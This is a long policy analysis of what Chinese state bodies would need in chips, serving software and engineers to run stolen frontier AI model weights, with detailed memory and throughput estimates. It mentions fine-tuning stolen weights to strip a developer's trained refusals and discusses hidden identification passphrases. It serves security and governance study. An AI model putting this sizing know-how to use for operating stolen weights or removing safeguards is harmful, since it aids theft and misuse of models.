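# Compute and machine-learning engineers as limits on which state body can run a stolen frontier AI model

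## What a stolen model needs before it is useful, and who in China might supply it

The weights of an artificial-intelligence model are the numbers that its training produces. The largest models have a trillion or more of them. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer, so the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given time, are a natural target for a foreign intelligence service. Researchers have written a good deal about how such a theft might happen and how companies could prevent it, but much less about what happens afterward. To get even one answer from the stolen weights, a hacking unit needs specialized chips, software that spreads the model over them, and engineers who can make the two work together.

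The unit may have none of these, in which case another body has to run the model, perhaps a military university or a company with a large cloud. A handoff is the transfer of a stolen model from the body that obtained it to another that operates it. It would change which part of the state controls the model and how many people know about the theft, and it would probably cause delay. There is more public evidence about China than about any other country, because its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have for years published tenders for the chips in question. An American agency with a foreign model would need the same things, though it could buy the chips legally.

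### From a file to a working model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections inside a neural network, which training adjusts repeatedly until the network performs well. A file of a trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight, or two terabytes at two bytes per weight. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, cited an estimate that the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, already took up terabytes.

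Inference means running a finished model to produce output. Software first cuts the input into short pieces of text called tokens, about four for every three English words by RAND's count. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each. To run at a usable speed, the weights must sit in the fast memory of accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H20 or Huawei's Ascend series. No single accelerator can hold a trillion weights, so operators split the model across one or more nodes. A node is a server that usually holds eight accelerators joined by fast links.

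Whoever holds the weights can also change them, for example by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. Fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the computing used for the original training. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, pointed out that a thief could use fine-tuning to remove the refusals that a developer trains into its model.

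Nevo did not think running a stolen model would be much of an obstacle. A thief would need some computing power, some skill in machine learning and knowledge of the model's architecture (the structure into which the weights fit), but Nevo called these "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. This view fits RAND's figures, which put reported training costs at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

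Those are 2024 figures for models announced in 2023. More importantly, a price per token is a poor guide to how much hardware a thief must own. A commercial provider loads the weights once and serves many customers from the same machines, so each customer pays for only a small share of them. A thief has to load the same terabytes for ten questions as for ten million. At RAND's price, ten million tokens would cost $50, but the thief would still have to buy a whole rack of accelerators to generate them. Renting would bring the low price back, but it would also put a valuable state secret on someone else's computers.

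Architecture looks like less of a problem. RAND thought that a thief might infer it from the weights, though Nevo added that this would not always work completely. Banerjee's informal post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, assumes that the weights reveal it. If the arrays of numbers in the stolen file still have their names and dimensions, an engineer can read off how many layers the model has and how wide they are. An engineer could learn far less from a bare string of numbers, and some design choices may exist only in the developer's code. But an intruder who can copy terabytes out of a company can probably copy the code as well. RAND also noted that the architecture contains far less information than the weights, that many more employees need to know it, and that an engineer could memorize it and leave with it.

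### Three levels of use

How much hardware and staff a thief needs depends on what it wants the model for.

The least demanding use of a stolen model is to load one copy and examine it by asking it questions. A few specialists can check that the copy is complete, test how well it performs tasks such as finding software flaws, and look for anything the developer may have hidden in it. Banerjee mentions a secret passphrase to which only the developer's own model responds, so that the company could recognize the model if a thief offered it to the public. The specialists need software that can run the model's architecture and enough accelerator memory to hold its weights. They can tolerate slow answers and restart the system when it crashes.

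In daily service, a whole unit relies on the model for ordinary work such as translating intercepted messages, sorting stolen documents or writing code. If 500 people each use a million tokens in an eight-hour day, the total is 500 million tokens, or about 17,000 per second. That much use per person is reasonable if the model works as an agent, taking many steps by itself and rereading its material at each one. At RAND's old price, this would cost $2,500 a day, which any intelligence service could afford. But the unit must find enough accelerators for the busiest hour, spares for the ones that fail, and engineers to keep the service running. If the documents are secret, the machines must also be on a network cleared to hold them, which rules out many of the places that might have accelerators to spare.

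Heavy use means adapting the model substantially or running very many copies of it at once. A light fine-tune to remove refusals needs little more compute or expertise than examining the model, but reinforcement learning needs a large cluster and researchers who have done it before. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as breaking into practice networks, and training software adjusts the weights according to its scores.

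Banerjee sees decent value in running many copies of a stolen model if its developer has not yet released it and it speeds up AI research. A thief would get that benefit only by using the model across a whole research program. Banerjee is doubtful about selling access to the public, arguing that a state such as Russia lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices.

A single state body might be able to examine a stolen model on its own, struggle to run it for daily use, and need outside help with anything more demanding. In that case, it would hand over the work months after the theft, or hand over only part of it.

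### The candidate operators

The two Chinese state bodies most likely to steal a frontier model are the Ministry of State Security (MSS) and the Cyberspace Force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The MSS is China's main civilian intelligence service, and American prosecutors have tied several hacking campaigns to its officers and contractors. Very little is publicly known about the computers it owns. The Cyberspace Force is responsible for the PLA's cyber operations. It was created in April 2024, when the PLA broke up its Strategic Support Force, and it inherited the military's network-intrusion and signals-intelligence work. Outsiders have long compared this role to that of the US National Security Agency.

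The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, in Wuxi, might be able to run a stolen model for the Cyberspace Force. The New York Times article *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* describes it as one of the force's principal research institutes. The institute specializes in supercomputers and helped lead China's effort to build machines capable of a billion billion calculations a second.

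The Academy of Military Science in Beijing is the PLA's leading research institution, and its work ranges from doctrine to weapons technology. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in Changsha, trains the PLA's engineers and built the Tianhe supercomputers. The United States has restricted exports to NUDT since 2015, but WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists both NUDT and the Jiangnan Institute among the military buyers of advanced computing hardware.

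Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou are government-backed civilian research institutes. Peng Cheng Lab has trained large language models on Huawei's accelerators. Zhejiang Lab began in 2017 as a joint venture of the provincial government, Zhejiang University and the internet company Alibaba. Either might take on a sensitive job for the state, but an intelligence service that gave it the job would have to share the secret with civilian scientists.

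Companies with large clouds, such as Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, already have the accelerators, software and engineers in one place because they run big models for paying customers. Some are national champions, which the government favors and relies on. But an intelligence officer might hesitate to give them a stolen model, because they have large workforces and their own models to promote.

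### Indirect evidence

No public source documents a state running stolen frontier weights. RAND found at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently: Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak helps much in estimating what a state would need to run a stolen model. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta was giving Llama to nearly anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. The largest version had 65 billion weights, few enough for well-equipped hobbyists to run, so we can learn little from its spread about the labor needed to run a model fifteen or thirty times that size.

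The recent accusations against China concern distillation, a different kind of copying in which a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused China-based AI companies of distilling American frontier models. The practice extends to the military, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models to power military AI* (2026), which summarizes a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications by the news agency Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank. The review found several military-linked institutions collecting the outputs of American models.

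These findings show that Chinese military researchers want the capabilities of American models, but they are weak evidence that the same researchers could run one. Someone who distills a model can choose a size that fits the hardware they have, whereas stolen weights come at the original model's full size.

The best public sources on hardware are procurement records. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, reviewed more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025 and found over 540 that name a particular accelerator. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on PLA procurement documents. A related CSET study examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

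A request for proposals shows that a unit wanted something, and an award also names the winning bidder, but neither proves delivery. The Wire China cautioned in *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* that the records did not show whether the restricted chips ever reached the military. Its separate investigation, *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, found contracts between Nvidia's Chinese partners and military-linked buyers, but could not establish that every deal included Nvidia products. Both articles relied on WireScreen's data, so they are not independent confirmation.

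An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "silly" to say the PLA relied on a few dozen second-hand chips, because China had more than enough domestic chips for every military purpose. Nvidia wants to sell in China, so it has an interest in arguing that restrictions are pointless. But a count of Nvidia chips in tenders does miss Huawei chips bought through other channels, purchases the PLA kept secret, and computing time rented under contracts that are not public. The count is least informative about the MSS, because all the buyers that WireScreen names are military. The MSS may have a thin public record only because it does not advertise its purchases.

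The leading American developers do not publish the size or design of their best systems, so a stolen model's needs have to be estimated from the nearest equivalents, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Several have between one and two trillion parameters (the learned numbers in a model, nearly all of them weights). Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about one trillion, and SiliconANGLE described its successor, Kimi K3, as the largest open-weight model up to July 2026. These models are fair substitutes for estimating memory, the need that matters most here, because the memory a model takes up depends mainly on how many weights it has and how many bytes each one occupies. PLA engineers would also practice on these models.

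A stolen model differs most from an open-weight one in what comes with the weights. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, count a model as open-weight only if the release includes the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that turns text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run it. A thief might get only some of these. Michaelov and colleagues also observe that a closed product is often more than a language model. It can include hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools, and the weights alone may perform worse than the full service. Closed models may also be larger than open ones, and a developer may have built its software around chips that China cannot easily get, such as Google's own accelerators. Nearly all of these differences make a stolen model harder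 to run than a downloaded one, so requirements measured on open-weight models are best read as a minimum. The exception is size, because if a developer has achieved frontier ability with fewer weights than Moonshot needed, the thief will need less memory than Moonshot's model suggests.

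## How many accelerators it takes to load and run a frontier model

The memory a stolen model needs sets the minimum number of accelerators that can run it. How many more are needed depends on how many people or programs use the model at once, how much text they feed it and how quickly they want answers.

### Memory

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, is the best-documented open-weight model of a suitable size. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they would fill 3.2 terabytes, but DeepSeek stores most of them in only 4 bits:

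1.6 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 0.8 terabytes

The real file is somewhat larger, because DeepSeek keeps some parameters in 8 bits.

V4-Pro is a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer contains many small networks called experts. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a profile by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 384 experts per layer, of which the model runs six for each token. It therefore uses only 49 billion parameters, about 3% of the total, per token. This saves a lot of arithmetic but no memory, because the next token may need a different six experts.

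The model also needs working memory. It keeps intermediate results for every token it has read or written, so that it does not have to process the whole text again for each new word. This store is the KV cache (for "keys and values"), and every active request has its own. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a formula for its size:

KV cache = values stored per token in each layer × layers × bytes per value × tokens × requests

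For Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot AI model with about one trillion parameters, the cache for a request of 8,000 tokens takes about 280 megabytes of memory. At 128,000 tokens it would take about 4.5 gigabytes, so a hundred such requests at once would need 450 gigabytes, nearly as much as the model's weights. Newer designs need less. DeepSeek reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of its earlier model V3.2's.

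vLLM is a free program for serving language models. Its guide to running V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend chips, vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, calls for at least two nodes of eight 128 GB accelerators, or four nodes of eight 64 GB ones. Both come to about 2 terabytes, two and a half times the size of the weights. One reason is that operators have to add memory in whole nodes. A single 128 GB node has 1,024 GB, and the guide's settings let the software use 90% of it, which would leave little room for anything besides the weights. The second node provides space for the KV cache, for temporary results and for parts of the model that the software copies to several accelerators.

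A single node is enough if its chips have slightly more memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits, and one version has 141 GB. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro*, published in August 2026 with contributors from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, describes running the model on one node of eight of these chips. With a million tokens of text per request, that node could handle only one request at a time, and two nodes could handle four.

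There are a few clues to the size of closed models. Elon Musk has said that Grok 4, from his company xAI, has 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5 in the same range as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but does not explain the basis for this estimate. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot charged for Kimi K2.6. Even after guessing that half of OpenAI's price was profit, Epoch AI took this as a sign that GPT-5.5 was significantly larger. Some informal estimates for the largest closed models are as high as 10 trillion parameters.

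If memory needs grow in proportion to V4-Pro's on Huawei's chips, they look like this:

| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Total memory | 128 GB accelerators | Whole nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 trillion (V4-Pro) | 0.8 TB | 2.0 TB | 16 | 2 |
| 3 trillion | 1.5 TB | 3.8 TB | 30 | 4 |
| 6 trillion | 3 TB | 7.7 TB | 60 | 8 |
| 10 trillion (assumed) | 5 TB | 12.8 TB | 100 | 13 |

Kimi K3's requirements match the table's second row. Its weights take up 1.49 terabytes in the version for Ascend, and the reference setup in vLLM's *Kimi K3* uses four of the 128 GB nodes. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user describes running the model with less memory, on two nodes of Nvidia H200s with 2.3 terabytes in total. At that ratio, a model of 10 trillion parameters would fit on fewer than 60 H200s, though with less room for long texts or many users. For a model of about a trillion parameters, vLLM's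 *Kimi K2.6* calls for only one 128 GB node.

These figures all assume 4-bit weights, but a stolen model might not be stored that way. DeepSeek trained V4 to tolerate the loss of precision. A thief who compressed another company's weights after training might lose some of the model's ability, and testing for that takes time. Not counting the KV cache, 10 trillion parameters would need 79 accelerators with 128 GB each at 8 bits, or 157 at 16 bits.

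### Reading and writing

To answer a request, a model first reads the whole input at once and builds the KV cache (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decode). Epoch AI estimated how long each stage takes by assuming that its speed is limited by either the chips' arithmetic or the movement of data out of their memory, whichever is slower.

Prefill depends mostly on arithmetic. Each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token:

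prefill time ≈ 2 × active parameters × input tokens × requests ÷ operations per second

Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, adds work that grows faster than the length of the text. Epoch applied the formulas to Kimi K2.6, which uses 32 billion parameters per token, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, so reading an 8,000-token request takes about a millisecond.

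Decode depends mostly on memory speed. To write each token, the chips must read through the weights and the KV cache again:

time per output token ≈ (bytes of weights + bytes of KV cache for all requests) ÷ memory bandwidth

Kimi K2.6 has 500 gigabytes of weights, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. That pass can produce a token for every request in progress, and each extra request adds about 0.0005 milliseconds to read its own cache. A batch of 870 requests therefore takes about one and a half times as long as a single request. Beyond that size, arithmetic becomes the limit, and a larger batch doesn't increase throughput. With 25,000-token inputs, batches reach that limit at about 130 requests.

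Batching makes a commercial provider's tokens much cheaper than those of a unit with a dozen users. The formula somewhat overstates the difference for a mixture-of-experts model, because with only a few requests the software can skip the experts that none of them need.

Epoch then compared its theory with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a model with the same basic design, on various Nvidia chips. On average, the theory predicted five times the speed engineers achieved, although the gap was smaller in the fastest runs. The theory fit the measurements best when Epoch assumed that the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, and lost another 5 milliseconds on each token. With these corrections and a method that drafts several tokens ahead, Epoch estimated that the rack would produce 400,000 tokens per second.

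Long inputs reduce the number of tokens that chips can generate per second. Epoch estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens per second if each request had 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million if each had 128,000.

### What an H20 can do

Epoch's estimates are for some of Nvidia's best chips. The LMSYS measurements are for chips closer to what a Chinese operator might have, but they come from experts who spent a lot of time tuning the software. One set of software changes more than doubled the speed at which the model generated text.

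To read prompts, the team used H20s with 96 GB of memory. Their best result was 8,450 input tokens per second per node of eight chips, with inputs of 256,000 tokens. With 4,000-token inputs, the same setup read 3,570 tokens per second per node. Epoch's first formula gives a ceiling of about 24,000 tokens per second per node for V4-Pro, since an H20 can perform roughly 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Attention, communication between chips and imperfect software account for the difference. Reading a million-token prompt took 43.7 seconds on four nodes.

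Groups of 32 chips, all the 141 GB version, generated the output. With 4,000 tokens of context and 32 requests per chip, each chip generated 703 tokens per second, or 22 per request. With a million tokens of context, each chip had room for only four requests and generated 177 tokens per second. Each request ran faster, at 44 tokens per second, because fewer requests shared the chip.

The H20 is much weaker at processing input than at generating output. Nvidia's newer B300 has about 46 times the H20's peak arithmetic speed but only 1.67 times its memory bandwidth. When LMSYS compared the best speeds for a single user, the B300 generated 384 tokens per second and the H20 generated 271. The gap would be far larger on a task with a lot of new input to process.

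### From 500 analysts to 10,000 agents

In the earlier example of daily service, a unit of 500 people uses about 17,000 tokens per second. If the model reads 25 tokens for every one it writes, the ratio that Epoch assumes for agents, it has to read about 16,700 tokens per second and write fewer than 700. Two nodes of H20s could just handle the reading. One node could keep up with the writing, but the KV caches need more space. If all 500 people have a conversation of up to 256,000 tokens open at once, the caches fill about 32 chips, or four nodes. The unit would therefore need six nodes, or 48 H20s, for a model the size of V4-Pro, plus spares and some extra capacity for busy hours. A model of 10 trillion parameters would need more accelerators than that just to load. It would take nearly 60 if it were packed as tightly as Kimi K3 was on the H200s, or about 100 at the more generous ratio of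 the setup for Huawei's chips.

Now suppose that a state wants 10,000 agents working at the same time, for example to search foreign software for flaws. At 22 tokens per second each, which is slower than most commercial services but tolerable for a program that nobody is watching, they write 220,000 tokens per second. The number of H20s needed for the writing depends on how much text each agent has in front of it:

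| Context per agent | Requests per chip | Tokens per second per request | H20s for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 32 | 22 | 313 |
| 128,000 tokens | 16 | 30 | 625 |
| 256,000 tokens | 16 | 29 | 625 |
| 512,000 tokens | 8 | 38 | 1,250 |
| 1 million tokens | 4 | 44 | 2,500 |

The middle rows are the most realistic. In a benchmark that SemiAnalysis built from recordings of real coding agents, the median input is 142,000 tokens and the median output is 444 (vLLM, 2026).

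Processing input can take more chips than generating output. At 25 input tokens per output token, the 10,000 agents require the model to process 5.5 million input tokens per second, which adds about 5,200 H20s at LMSYS's best speed. Most of this input is repeated, because an agent resends its whole history at every step. If the software has kept the KV cache from the previous step, it needs to process only the new tokens. With 90% of the input cached, processing the rest takes about 520 H20s.

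That figure is too low for coding agents. They keep more than 90% of their input in the cache, but they read far more than 25 tokens for each one they write. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of recorded coding sessions, found that 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache. For the same data, which cover 43 developers, *TokTier* (2026) reports 54.9 billion input tokens, 2.34 billion of them new, and 187 million output tokens. That is 12.5 new input tokens for each output token, five times the ratio used in the calculation above.

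An organization that runs its own model may do worse. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compared a period of work with Anthropic's Claude Opus, used over the internet, with a period of similar output from GLM, a Chinese open-weight model running on local machines. The cache covered 99.3% of input for Opus and 86.4% for GLM. Since GLM also wrote much less, it had to process about 24 new tokens for every one it produced:

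| Pattern of use | New input tokens per output token | H20s for reading |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 1, 90% cached | 2.5 | 520 |
| Claude Opus over the internet | 5.3 | 1,100 |
| TraceLab's coding sessions | 12.5 | 2,600 |
| GLM on local machines | 24 | 5,000 |
| 25 to 1, nothing cached | 25 | 5,200 |

With TraceLab's pattern and contexts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, the 10,000 agents need roughly 3,200 H20s, or 400 nodes. This is probably too high, because it assumes that every agent writes without a pause, while real agents stop to wait for the programs they run. But their caches still take up memory while they wait, and if the software deletes them, the model has to read everything again. *TokTier* found that, on average, 96% of the next input was still in the cache after a gap of less than a minute, but only 17% after more than an hour.

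Far fewer chips would be needed if they were better. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes a test in which a server with eight B300s served 384 agents at once by replaying recorded sessions, including their pauses. At that rate, 27 such servers, or 216 chips, could serve 10,000 agents. The test is more lenient than the H20 example because the agents were not always busy, but most of the difference probably comes from the B300's advantage in reading.

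For Huawei's chips, vLLM's guide gives settings but no speeds. Its layout for heavy traffic uses two nodes to read prompts and two to write output, and it limits the writing side to 128 requests at a time. At that limit, 10,000 agents would need about 2,500 of the 128 GB accelerators. The guide warns that its settings are not the best for every case, so this figure is only rough.

A stolen model could also take much less or more computation to run than V4-Pro. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), so it needs about twice as much arithmetic per token as V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller model that uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. How many parameters the leading American models use per token is not public. If one of them used 500 billion, reading would take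 about ten times as many chips as it does for V4-Pro.

### Whether running costs protect a stolen model

In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in 2024, Sella Nevo called the computing needed for inference "negligible" compared with training a model like GPT-4, which had taken thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one accelerator working for a year). Nevo mainly worried that someone would use a stolen model "to do something terrible", which might not require many copies.

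The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that running costs could make stealing a model less attractive. Developers had found that they could improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, instead of training a larger model. Ord considered a future in which training stalls at about the level of GPT-5 while the computing spent on each task grows a hundredfold. A thief would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for inference, which would make up most of the total cost at a large scale.

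Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) made an earlier, more forceful version of the argument. In it, Ord wrote that a thief who used the model as widely as its developer would spend much more on inference than the original training had cost. By October, Ord claimed only that heavy inference would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. A similar post, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, pointed out that terrorists would struggle to pay for much output, and that if one state stole another's model, the state with more chips and power could still get more out of it.

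Nevo's view is right for examining a stolen model. One or two nodes can load a model the size of V4-Pro, and even a model with 10 trillion parameters needs only about 13. A team could use fewer nodes by keeping some weights in ordinary server memory and accepting very slow answers. Nevo's view also holds fairly well for daily service, at least if the model is no larger than V4-Pro, since 48 H20s are a small purchase for a state.

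The 10,000 agents fit Ord's argument better. Running 3,200 H20s for a year uses 3,200 GPU-years, which is on the scale of Nevo's figure for training GPT-4, though the chips differ and training runs have grown a great deal since. If each problem needs a hundred parallel attempts, the 10,000 agents can work on only a hundred problems at a time. A state with a few dozen accelerators would have the same weights as the developer but could do only a tiny fraction of the work.

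Ord made an exception for thieves who want very good performance on only a few tasks, such as providing information about chemical or biological weapons. The exception also matters for espionage, because a hacking unit may care about a single well-defended network. On LMSYS's figures, 100 agents attacking one problem in parallel would fit on two nodes for writing and four for reading, a total of 48 H20s, the same as for the 500 analysts. Using more inference per task helps such a thief get more out of whatever model it has stolen.

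Ord's scenario also depends on training coming to a standstill, but so far models have kept growing. Moonshot's went from one trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion in about a year. A thief needs more accelerators to start running a larger model, but more of the ability is in the weights. Developers can also use inference to put more ability into the weights, as Ord discusses, by letting a model work on problems at great length and training a new model on the best results. Someone who steals the new model gets much of the benefit of that computing without paying for it.

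## Serving software and the work of fitting a model to other chips

The chip counts above assume that the chips are running good software. For a popular open-weight model, anyone can download that software, often on the day the model comes out. A stolen model may come with no software, or with programs written for chips the thief doesn't have.

### What serving software does

Serving software uses a file of weights to answer questions. It supplies the model's design, which specifies what calculations to perform, in what order, and how each layer's result feeds into the next. This design must match the one the developer used in training almost exactly, because the weights don't work with a different one.

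The software also divides the model among the chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, it can put whole experts on different chips or give each chip a slice of every expert. The LMSYS team switched from whole experts to slices for reading prompts on H20s. Keeping experts whole reduced the data sent between chips, but real text used some experts far more than others, so the other chips had to wait for the ones holding the busiest experts.

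While the model runs, a scheduler decides which requests to process together, where to store each one's KV cache and when to delete it. Kernels, short programs that each perform one operation on one type of chip, do the calculations. A kernel for an Nvidia chip won't run on a Huawei chip, and it may not suit a different Nvidia chip either. Nvidia's H20, for instance, has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so LMSYS used kernels that store the experts' weights in 4 bits but calculate in 8.

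Few organizations write all of this themselves. Most start from a free program called an engine, such as vLLM or its main rival, SGLang, which LMSYS used for its H20 study. Chip makers also have their own engines, including Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and AMD's ATOM.

### What an open release includes

Besides the weights, an open release usually includes the architecture, the tokenizer and reference code, which gives engineers a correct version to compare with their own. It also sets out the prompt format, including how to mark where a user's message ends and the model's answer should begin, and how the model calls a tool such as a search engine. The developer also recommends settings, such as how much randomness to allow when choosing each token.

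Engines need all these details. The setup in vLLM's guide for Ascend chips uses a tokenizer mode, a tool-request parser and a reasoning parser, each specific to DeepSeek-V4. In October 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the engine behind its own service. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026), DeepSeek released it with a separate component that processes a model's input and output the same way the company's service does.

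If a thief has only part of this, engineers have to guess the rest and run the model to check their guesses. A big mistake produces obvious gibberish, but after a small one the model still writes fluent text and only reasons a little worse, so the engineers may not know whether they are seeing their own error or the model's real limits. That makes it hard to tell when the work is finished, which is the main reason the missing parts cause delay.

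Developers of open models also help engine builders before a release. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* describes the work needed to have SGLang ready for V4 at its launch. Each layer of the model combines a detailed memory of the last 128 tokens with one of two kinds of compressed memory for earlier text. SGLang therefore had to keep five separate stores consistent. Its existing method of reusing the KV cache could not do this, so the team designed a new one. They also wrote new kernels, one of which cut a step in the attention calculation from more than 100 microseconds to about 15. To support reinforcement learning, they rebuilt most of the operations used in training. The post has 13 authors, credits 12 other people and thanks DeepSeek for its "Day-0 collaboration". A thief who stole a model with an equally unusual design would have to do similar work without the designers' help.

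### DeepSeek V4's first 43 days

The best record of how long such work takes is SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), which reports tests of V4-Pro on several chips and engines from its release in April until early June.

On Nvidia chips, vLLM and SGLang both ran the model immediately, mostly without major problems. But in a launch-day test on one type of Nvidia chip, LMSYS found that an open engine, which it did not name, crashed at startup with a setting that should have made it faster. The engine also failed to answer prompts of more than 200,000 tokens before the testers gave up. LMSYS supports a competing engine and acknowledged that it might have missed a configuration that worked.

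AMD's MI355X did much worse, generating only one or two tokens per second for each user on the first day, because it ran standard code in place of kernels that AMD had not yet written or that crashed. AMD's own engine, ATOM, could handle only one request at a time. By day 26, AMD's engineers had made the chip more than 100 times faster with SGLang, almost entirely by replacing the standard code with proper kernels.

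The one or two tokens per second that AMD reached on its first day would be enough for someone who only wants to examine a stolen model. At that speed, a 500-word answer takes about 6 to 11 minutes. But current models often reason at length before they answer, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about one and a half to three hours, which is too slow for any unit's daily work.

Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM had a more worrying problem. One of its kernels was written for internal data 4,096 numbers wide, the width used in the smaller V4-Flash, but V4-Pro's is 7,168 wide. At first, the engine stopped with an error message. Nvidia's engineers then removed the check that produced the message, and the engine ran but silently corrupted the model's calculations and generated invalid text. This continued for more than a week under the default settings. Shan and colleagues eventually wrote the fix themselves,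 and Nvidia took another few days to approve it.

Nvidia had the reference code, a public model and outside testers, and its mistake involved a single number. A thief's engineers could make many such mistakes, and no outside testers would check their work.

### Getting more out of the same chips

Performance kept improving on the chips that had worked from the start. On Nvidia's B200, Shan and colleagues measured a rise from 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt at launch to nearly 500,000 by June 5, through software changes alone. They credited the improvements across all chips to thousands of hours of engineering.

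The H20 study gives the clearest figures for a chip that is common in China. With 4,000 tokens of context and 32 requests per chip, LMSYS raised output from 320 to 703 tokens per second per H20. Merging two steps so that the chip no longer wrote an intermediate result to memory and read it back increased speed by 44%. Reorganizing the step that rescores drafted tokens added 23%. Recording which experts typical requests used and distributing the busy experts more evenly added another 13.5%.

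Without this work, the 10,000 agents in the earlier example would need about 690 H20s for writing instead of 313. The difference is larger with long texts. At a million tokens of context, the earlier versions of the system could fit one request per chip and the final version could fit four, so the same agents would need 10,000 H20s instead of 2,500. A state body with weak engineers would therefore need about two to four times as many chips as one with strong engineers.

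Some of these gains would carry over to a stolen model that resembled DeepSeek's, because LMSYS has published much of the code. But the team also had to fit its setup to the workload. It used two nodes per copy of the model to read short prompts and four to read long ones, and other arrangements to give fast answers or serve many users. It also tuned its kernels to patterns in real traffic, and an operator has no such traffic until people start using the model. A unit that only wants to examine a model can skip nearly all of this tuning.

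### Moving a model to Huawei's chips

A Chinese operator without enough Nvidia chips would probably use Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei's basic toolkit for these chips, CANN, does what CUDA does for Nvidia's. On top of CANN, Huawei offers a serving engine called MindIE and also supports vLLM and SGLang. Another Huawei engine builds on vLLM's framework and runs it on Huawei's own software, according to a presentation by the head of a Huawei software laboratory (Tan (2025), *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models*). Engineers who have used vLLM on Nvidia chips can therefore apply much of what they know, but the software layers beneath it are different.

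The chips also differ. An Ascend 950 has separate cores for multiplying large tables of numbers and for simpler operations, and kernels have to keep both busy. A small processor on the chip schedules the work. Code that isn't written for these features may give correct answers but leave much of the hardware unused.

For years, nearly everyone tuned their software for Nvidia chips first. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chu (2026) acknowledges that the teams working with Huawei's Ascend chips had to spend a lot of time adapting that software, with "high barriers and slow returns". When DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, only Nvidia's software could run them on the first day. For V4, Shan and colleagues counted two systems that worked immediately, Nvidia's and Huawei's, and DeepSeek used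 Huawei chips for part of its own service from the start.

That is progress, but V4 is close to a best case for fitting a model to other chips. DeepSeek designed it partly with Huawei's Ascend chips in mind, and Huawei published a tuning guide and its own speed measurements on launch day. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) describes the companies' later joint work on a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips and on tools including TileLang, a programming language meant to be easier than CUDA. An American model designed for Nvidia's or Google's chips would have had none of this preparation.

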